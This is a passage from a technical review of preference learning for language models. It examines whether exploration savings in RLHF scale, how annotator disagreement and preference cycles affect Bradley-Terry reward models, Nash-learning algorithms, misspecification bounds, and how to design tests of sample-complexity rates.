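where $n$ is the number of labels. The constant $a$ is the number at which the win rate is 50%, and $b$ sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. They then extended both curves and read off how many offline labels would match a million labels with exploration. The answer was a billion.

The paper's two headline savings are enough to work out how the exponents must compare. Let $\rho$ be the exponent for exploration divided by the exponent for offline training. The two win rates are equal when

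$$\left(\frac{n_{\text{off}}}{a_{\text{off}}}\right)^{b_{\text{off}}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{exp}}}{a_{\text{exp}}}\right)^{b_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{n_{\text{off}}}{n_{\text{exp}}} \;\propto\; n_{\text{exp}}^{\,\rho-1}.$$

Between 20,000 and a million labels, $n_{\text{exp}}$ grows by a factor of 50 and the saving grows from 10 to 1,000, a factor of 100. Therefore $50^{\rho-1} = 100$, and

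$$\rho = 1 + \frac{\log 100}{\log 50} \approx 2.2.$$

So the projection requires the exponent with which loss falls as labels are added to be about 2.2 times as large under exploration as under offline training. If the exponents were equal, the saving would be tenfold at every scale. The table shows the saving at a million labels for other ratios of the exponents, assuming a tenfold saving at 20,000.

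| Ratio of exponents, $\rho$ | Saving at one million labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1,000 |
| 2.4 | 2,400 |

An error of 10% in the ratio more than doubles the saving or cuts it in half.

The saving is so sensitive because the offline curve is likely to be very flat. Suppose, for illustration, that exploration reaches a 75% win rate with 20,000 labels, that offline training reaches it with 200,000, and that the offline exponent is 0.1. The fitted curves would then predict an 89% win rate for exploration at a million labels, which offline training would need a billion labels to match. If exploration actually reached 85%, offline training would need only 33 million labels to match it, and the saving would fall from 1,000-fold to 33-fold.

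The same flatness affects the tenfold result, but much less. With these illustrative numbers, a one-point error in the win rate would change the matching number of offline labels by about half.

The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100% as labels accumulate, but the curves leveled off in the 2024 experiment. Training the whole reward model and the policy should raise the maximum win rate, though it presumably stays below 100% for a model of fixed size.

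### Whether the saving should grow

Many of the theorems on exploration predict a better constant but not a better exponent. XPO's bound improves the coverage factor, but the number of labels still grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the guaranteed saving is the same at any accuracy. Das and colleagues' and Mehta and colleagues' bounds for active selection also keep the ordinary $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate. None of these bounds gives reason to expect a saving that grows a hundredfold between 20,000 and a million labels.

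Kim and colleagues' theory of improving coverage allows the saving to grow, up to a limit. In the earlier example with a coverage coefficient of a million, on-policy sampling gives a saving of about 22-fold at a distance of 0.1 from the optimal parameters and 10,000-fold at 0.001. At smaller distances, ordinary statistical error dominates and the saving stays at 10,000-fold. A curve fitted to the period of growth would therefore overestimate the later saving. The theory also concerns on-policy sampling without an exploration term.

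A growing saving is also possible in a simple model proposed by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $n$ comparisons are chosen without regard to the rewards, and the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $K$, the average gain in reward is at most

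$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pn)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt. To show that a gain of this order is achievable, they compare every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2n}$ responses.

Ranking 1,000 responses by comparing every pair takes 499,500 labels. If the labels are free of noise, a learner that chooses each comparison based on earlier answers can use a standard sorting algorithm to get the same ranking from about 9,000, a 56-fold saving. For 10,000 responses, it needs about 124,000 labels instead of 50 million, a saving of about 400-fold. The saving from choosing comparisons adaptively can therefore grow with the number of responses. But real labels are noisy, a reward model can score many responses without comparing them, and a smaller fixed dataset might do nearly as well as comparing every pair. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection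 to future work.

Experiments by Aouad and colleagues are also relevant to the shape of the fitted curves. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that leads another by a large reward gap $\Delta$ loses about $e^{-\Delta}$ of the time. If this loss rate shrinks like $n^{-b}$, the gap must grow like $b\log n$, but only roughly, because the gap varies between prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on fixed sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, and measured the result with a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

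With the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log n}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in reward, and one proportional to $\log n$ explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, $\log n$ fitted very slightly better. For the two larger reward models with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log n}$ fitted significantly better.

The two curves are nearly the same over the measured range but separate beyond it. If both are drawn through the same rewards at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the $\sqrt{\log n}$ curve needs 23 billion comparisons to reach the level that the $\log n$ curve reaches at one billion. The saving from exploration would be even larger than projected if only offline training follows the slower curve, but it could be much smaller if exploration slows down too. Offline measurements can't determine which of these is the case.

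The bound also shows that, for a fixed $K$, adding labels stops increasing the reward once $\log(1+2pn)$ exceeds $K$. Further gains would require the policy to move further from the reference.

### Limits of the experiment and responses to it

Asghari and colleagues prove no theorem about their algorithm, so its performance is not guaranteed beyond the range they measured. Their annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and their reward model assumes the same model. People's choices may not fit any such model, so some error could remain however many labels they give, and the fitted curve has no term for that error.

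The simulated annotator also judges the final win rates. This helps every algorithm in the comparison, but the one that learns the annotator's preferences fastest may benefit most from any quirks in them. High win rates can also hide a loss of general abilities, so Oh and colleagues recommend reporting benchmark scores alongside them.

The paper gives the batch sizes and the sizes of the ensemble's networks, but the team withheld details needed to reproduce the experiment. No independent group appears to have repeated it since March 2026. The Weekly Salt judged the measured saving solid within the simulator, but the broader scaling claim much less so because it was extrapolated. Singhal and colleagues cite the work but do not compare AERO with it. Their results support the general approach of using an ensemble to decide what to label, though their annotator was also a reward model, one that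 made no random errors.

A large developer could afford to test the tenfold saving with human labels. At the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimate, 20,000 labels cost $26,000 and the 200,000 for offline training cost $260,000. Speed is a greater obstacle. The online run collects its 20,000 labels in 313 batches, and each batch has to be labeled before the next one begins. If annotators took an hour per batch and worked around the clock, the run would take 13 days, and a million labels would take about 21 months.

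Fewer than a million labels would be enough to test whether the saving grows with the number of labels, and a simulated annotator could supply them. If the fitted curves are right, 40,000 labels with exploration should match about 900,000 offline labels. If the saving stays at tenfold, they should match 400,000.

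## Whether the assumptions and the tests match real use

A simulated annotator usually gives every response a fixed reward and chooses between responses based on those rewards. People disagree, and the theory allows for this only if they differ at random. The Bradley-Terry model gives a worse response some chance of winning, so random disagreement is noise that averages out with more labels. If annotators want different things, some of the error may remain however many labels developers collect.

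### Disagreement between annotators

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured disagreement in MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed about half the time.

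These figures don't by themselves contradict the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose every annotator independently picks the better response 82% of the time and nobody declares a tie. Among comparisons where two crowdworkers agree with each other and two experts agree with each other, the two pairs would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that the differences are systematic. Annotators preferred different responses, with at least one preference more than slight, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, another dataset with several annotators per pair. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded likely reasons for the disagreement. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as style or an ambiguous prompt. The preferred level of detail played a part in 38% of cases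 in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. The researchers' readings agreed only moderately with one another, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Bradley-Terry reward models trained on these datasets favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Developers often add to the problem by collecting several judgements of a pair and training only on the majority choice. If one response's reward is higher by 1, each annotator picks it 73% of the time, but a majority of three picks it 82% of the time, so a model fitted to the majority choices estimates a gap of 1.5. Smaller gaps grow by about the same factor, so the policy trains as if $\beta$ were a third lower. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on every annotator's label favoured one response less strongly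 than those trained on majority choices.

### What the fitted reward means when groups differ

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a short answer, with a reward gap of 3, and the other 40% need a detailed one, with a gap of 10 in the opposite direction. The detailed answer's average reward is 2.2 higher. But the short answer wins 57% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives it a reward 0.29 higher. More labels make this estimate more precise but no closer to the average.

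This is an instance of a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) summarizes. When preferences depend on something the learner can't see, such as who the annotator is, and pairs are drawn uniformly, the fit ranks responses by their average chance of winning. This average is called the Borda count, after a voting rule. The resulting ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward because it ignores how much each person gains or loses.

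Pairwise labels may not reveal that annotators fall into groups with different preferences. If half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because the two groups never rank B first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that no finite dataset of pairwise comparisons alone can identify the mix of annotator types, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three responses.

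One can still estimate groups by assuming a particular form for each group's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) assumes that each choice follows one of several Bradley-Terry rankings, with some choices made at random. The paper applies this model to people's answers in the Moral Machine experiment, which asks whom a runaway car should spare. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, gives priority to children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, ranks doctors and executives ahead of them, and the remaining 15% follows neither pattern. These choices are unlike choices between chat responses, and no independent evidence confirms the components, but a single ranking would have hidden a large minority view.

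### Preferences that go in circles

No set of rewards can represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Cycles can arise even if every annotator applies a sensible rule. *ELSPR* (2025), a study of language models used as judges, gives the example of preferring whichever response is better on at least two of three qualities. If the responses rank A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for clarity; and C, A, B for brevity, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two qualities. Cycles can also appear when responses are too similar to tell apart.

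Language models supply many of the labels in practice, and their choices also contain cycles. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates are hard to interpret on their own because noise produces cycles too. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly produces a cycle 12.7% of the time when comparing three responses whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

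Chawla and colleagues used a test that separates noise from real inconsistency. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, any single ranking with independent noise implies that A beats C at least 80% of the time. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of items in four tasks, repeatedly and in both orders. The violations of this rule were larger than one noisy ranking could explain, even with the prompt wording and order held fixed. Two of the tasks were factual, such as which of two cities has more people, so some of the inconsistency comes from confusion rather than competing values.

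Cycles also make the fitted ranking depend on which pairs annotators see. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, the Bradley-Terry fit puts A first. If nearly all are between B and C, it puts B first. An online algorithm that moves toward the current winner changes which pairs it collects, so the ranking may keep changing. The earlier theorems about on-policy sampling rule this out by assuming that one ranking is right for all data.

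### Nash learning from general preferences

One reply is to drop rewards and treat training as a game between two policies, each trying to write the response that people prefer. The approach is called Nash learning from human feedback. With a general preference model $P$, the policies solve

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\; P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

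The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can do better by changing alone. In the cycle above, a policy that always gives A loses 70% of the time to one that always gives C. A policy that gives each response a third of the time loses at most half the time to any other policy. This uniform policy is the equilibrium if the reference policy is also uniform. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, even with no KL penalty, the equilibrium has to mix responses whenever no single response wins a majority against each of the others.

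Nash learning doesn't help the minority in the example with short and detailed answers. The short answer wins 57% of comparisons, so at small $\beta$ the equilibrium policy nearly always gives it. The method handles cyclic preferences, but it still ignores how strongly people prefer an answer.

Exploration is at least as hard here as with rewards, because the learner needs data on any opponent that might beat its policy. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, study INPO, an existing method that repeatedly moves the policy toward responses that beat its current version. They construct a problem on which INPO stays a constant distance from the equilibrium, with probability at least $1-\delta$, whenever

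$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)},$$

where $n$ is the batch size and $T$ the number of rounds. For an even chance of failure at $\beta = 0.02$, that is roughly 34,000 comparisons.

Their algorithm ENPO avoids the exponential factor with two additions. A fine-tuning term on the policy's own recent responses keeps each new policy close to the last. A separate explorer policy supplies opponents, chosen where the data so far leave the most uncertainty about the policy. The regret bound grows like $\sqrt{T}$, but $T$ counts rounds, and each round uses many labels. A response's value depends on the current opponent, so in every round ENPO re-estimates how often each response collected so far beats the latest policy. Under the theorem's schedule, round $t$ uses $t^2(t+1)$ labels, and 100 rounds use about 26 million. If the average shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, the number of labels needed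 to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^8$. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to minimize the batch size, so a schedule that needs fewer labels may exist.

A variant called BENPO has total regret of order $d\log(T|\mathcal{P}|)/\beta$, where $\mathcal{P}$ is the class of preference models and $d$ measures its complexity. This keeps the logarithmic growth that Wu and colleagues proved for greedy sampling and removes their factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. But BENPO must solve the whole game under an estimated preference model in every round, which is impractical for a language model.

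More structure makes the problem easier. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* uses a bilinear preference model, which can represent the three-way cycle with only two features per response by placing A, B and C at equal angles around a circle. The paper proves that the shortfall from equilibrium is at most proportional to the square of the error in the fitted model. Earlier proofs of such fast rates relied on the closed-form solution for KL, but this one works for any strongly convex penalty. The proof assumes that the features of the available responses vary enough in every direction, and this coverage assumption is hard to check.

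### When the model class is wrong or the labels are old

Cycles and hidden groups are examples of misspecification, meaning that no model in the class is correct. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, bound the cost of this for an optimistic online algorithm. Suppose some reward model in the class is within $\zeta$ of the true reward on every response. Then

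$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(d\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|\,T/\delta) + T\zeta^2\Big),$$

where $d$ is the eluder dimension. The first term is the usual logarithmic regret, and the second grows with every round. Dividing by $T$ leaves an average shortfall of about $\zeta^2/\beta$ that more data can't remove. With $\zeta = 0.05$, this is 0.025 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.25 at $\beta = 0.01$, ignoring constants. If $d$ is 100 and the logarithm is 20, the two terms are equal after 800,000 rounds, and further rounds bring little improvement.

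The result is encouraging when $\zeta$ is small compared with $\beta$, because the error is squared in the bound. But $\zeta$ is the largest error on any response, including nonsense that the policy would never produce. The learner also observes numerical rewards rather than comparisons, which Hong and colleagues leave to future work. Comparisons could add another problem, because the true reward in the bound may not exist if people disagree.

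Old labels cause a related problem because poor coverage can magnify a reward model's error as the policy moves away from the training data. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove a bound much like Huang and colleagues' that also allows the prompts to change. It splits the coverage coefficient into one factor for the prompts and another for the responses.

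For example, if programming questions make up 1% of the prompts in a preference dataset and 20% of those in real use, the prompt factor is about 2.2. For the policy that always gives C in the earlier three-response example, the response factor is $\sqrt{500}$, or 22. Multiplied, the two factors could turn an average error of 0.05 on the training data into an error of 2.4, more than the reward range of 1 that the theorem assumes. The bound is a worst case, but it shows that both choosing representative prompts and exploring responses can matter. It doesn't give the number of labels needed, because the reward error in the bound can't be observed directly from comparisons.

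### Coverage, reward range and dimension in real models

The bounds depend on quantities that the papers generally do not measure in real language models, though there is some indirect evidence for three of the most important.

Coverage is hard to measure because the optimal policy is unknown, but win rates can be measured. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) proves that if one policy nearly always beats another, the two can't overlap much. For a single prompt, its inequality implies that the average-ratio coefficient $C_1$ is at least 2.2 if the reference policy wins 5% of comparisons with the trained policy, and at least 7.5 if it wins 1%. The true coefficient could still be in the millions.

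The confidence with which reward models predict choices is a rough guide to the reward range. On pairs where the annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed, a 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork gave the preferred response an average 84% chance of winning, equivalent to a reward gap of 1.7. At that range, the factor $e^{4R_{\max}}$ in XPO's bound would be about 900. But the theorem uses the largest gap, not the average, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that reward differences vary widely in large datasets such as UltraFeedback, with many pairs clearly separating good responses from bad ones. Comparisons can't reveal very large gaps anyway. If annotators choose at random 2% of the time, no response can win more than 99% of comparisons, so any gap above 4.6 looks the same.

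The evidence on dimension is even weaker. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) splits preferences into as many as 2,048 or 4,096 independent directions, each acting as a separate reward. It leaves open whether the last hundred or so reflect real differences in taste or only noise. This matters for a bound that grows like $d^2$, which would be about 1,700 times larger with 4,096 directions than with 100.

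### What would count as a test of a rate

A sample-complexity theorem predicts how performance changes with the number of labels, so a test has to vary that number over a wide range. Suppose the best achievable win rate is unknown, and one theory predicts that the shortfall from it falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$ while another predicts $1/n$. The test can then compare only the gains between label budgets. If going from 10,000 labels to 20,000 adds 3 percentage points, the next doubling should add 2.1 points under the first theory and 1.5 under the second. If the budgets are instead 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels, and the first increase adds 10 points, the next should add 3.2 points or 1.0, so the predictions differ by 2.2 points instead of 0.6.

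Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Nan and colleagues trained each of their models three times. The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and 1.9 to 5.4 points on Arena-Hard. If the standard deviation is 2 points, separating the two theories at two standard errors takes about 150 runs per budget in the example with doublings and about eight in the example with tenfold increases. Detecting a two-point gap between two algorithms at the same threshold also takes eight runs of each. The gains reported for XPO and SE-POPO come from single runs, so they may partly reflect chance.

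A fair test should tune the baseline as much as the new method. It should also vary the quantity that supposedly makes the problem hard. If passive exploration fails because good responses are rare, its disadvantage should grow as they become rarer. One could group prompts by how often the reference policy produces a response that the annotator rates highly, for instance once in 10, 100 or 1,000 samples. Passive sampling should need about ten times as many labels to find a good response in each successive group, while successful exploration should need far fewer. With a simulated annotator, this test would require only computation.

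Nan and colleagues came close to testing the dependence on $\beta$. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO and with DENPO, a simplified version of their own algorithm, at several settings. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The starting model scored 28.6%.

| $\beta$ | Step size, relative to the default | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 1 | 45.8% | 44.3% |
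| 0.0025 | 2 | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| 0.00125 | 4 | 39.6% | 47.5% |
| 0.000625 | 8 | 26.8% | 47.9% |

As the theory would suggest, INPO gets worse as $\beta$ falls and DENPO doesn't. But the step size also grows as $\beta$ falls, and Nan and colleagues attribute INPO's decline to large steps. The two methods also used different numbers of responses per prompt. At $\beta = 0.0025$, INPO would need more than $10^{42}$ comparisons on their constructed problem, yet in the experiment it gained 17 points in three rounds, so these prompts are nothing like the constructed problem. Missing a rare good response also wouldn't explain why INPO finished below the starting model at the last setting. The experiment shows that DENPO is more stable, which is useful, but it provides little evidence about exploration.

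Studies have generally found diminishing returns to more data. Hou and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that larger and more varied datasets improved reward models, but that RLHF gained less than pre-training from additional computation. With the same reward model, larger policies also gained less from RLHF than smaller ones. Later experiments by Banerjee and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues also show diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons widely enough to test a rate, but they used fixed datasets, so they did not test any of the online theories.

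### Who judges the result

The choice of judge can affect a model's score as much as the choice of algorithm. In Nan and colleagues' experiment, the best DENPO model led the default INPO model by 4.6 points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 2.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo. The same INPO model scored 53.7% with one judge and 45.8% with the other.

Changing who labels the pairs has a smaller effect on average scores. Jha found that replacing expert labels with crowd labels left the ranking of the six models in MultiPref unchanged, though their win rates shifted with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Shifts of that size would give two models 2 points apart about a 22% chance of changing places. Averages hide most of the disagreement over individual pairs, which are what a reward model trains on.

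Language models are inconsistent judges in ways that most simulated annotators are not. Jha tested three open-weight models on MultiPref and found that swapping the order of the two responses reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs. When only the answer format changed, one judge gave the same verdict on just 47% of pairs. Judging every pair in both orders removes the average effect of position but requires twice as many judgments. All three judges also agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points. Jha suggests, without testing it, that this is because crowdworkers supplied much of the preference data used to train the judges. An algorithm that learns quickly from such a judge may be learning one group's preferences.

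Response length is another possible source of error. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a slight preference for longer responses, but length and positive wording together were not enough to explain reward models' decisions. Adjusting win rates for length corrects for the average preference but not for individual tastes, and differing preferences for detail were the most common source of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues recorded. Length matters for exploration terms that lower the probability of typical responses, because Chen and colleagues found that theirs tended to make responses longer.

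### Preference data in 2026

Laboratories now collect preferences as part of a much larger process. In the typical recipe Lambert describes, a model writes new responses over many rounds, and a reward model or a language-model judge scores them. Developers then train on the results with DPO, PPO or rejection sampling, which keeps only the best responses. Some 2026 recipes, starting with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, first train a separate specialist model for each domain. The specialists then score the final model's own responses token by token, and the final model learns from those scores. Language models also do much of the grading in reinforcement learning when a program can't check the answer.

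Models can label preferences cheaply, so getting accurate labels becomes harder than getting enough of them. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, which many experiments on preference algorithms use. *When Data is the Algorithm* found that these ratings often conflict with the judgements of a specialized reward model. If the judge is consistently wrong, an algorithm that needs fewer labels will learn the wrong preferences from fewer labels.

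Generating responses now also takes a lot of time and computation. Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computation in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. In one day of a Microsoft training run, the median attempt took 2 minutes for instruction-following tasks and 93 minutes for software engineering. When a response takes an hour and a half to produce and a model can grade it quickly, the number of responses matters more than the number of labels. Methods that generate sixteen or twenty candidates to label only two are then inefficient, except where only people can judge the result.

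Among the methods that came out of the theory, DPO is by far the most widely used. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes a DPO loss with an added fine-tuning term on the preferred responses, as in RPO. Meta added the term to stabilize training and keep those responses from becoming less likely, and did not rely on the argument from pessimism. Generating new responses in repeated rounds is also standard, but developers were already doing this in 2022, before most of the theorems about on-policy sampling. Lambert's overview of recipes from InstructGPT to MiMo-V2-Flash mentions no exploration bonus, chi-squared penalty or uncertainty-based choice of pairs. But the overview is brief and could easily omit a small extra loss term, and companies don't publish everything they do.
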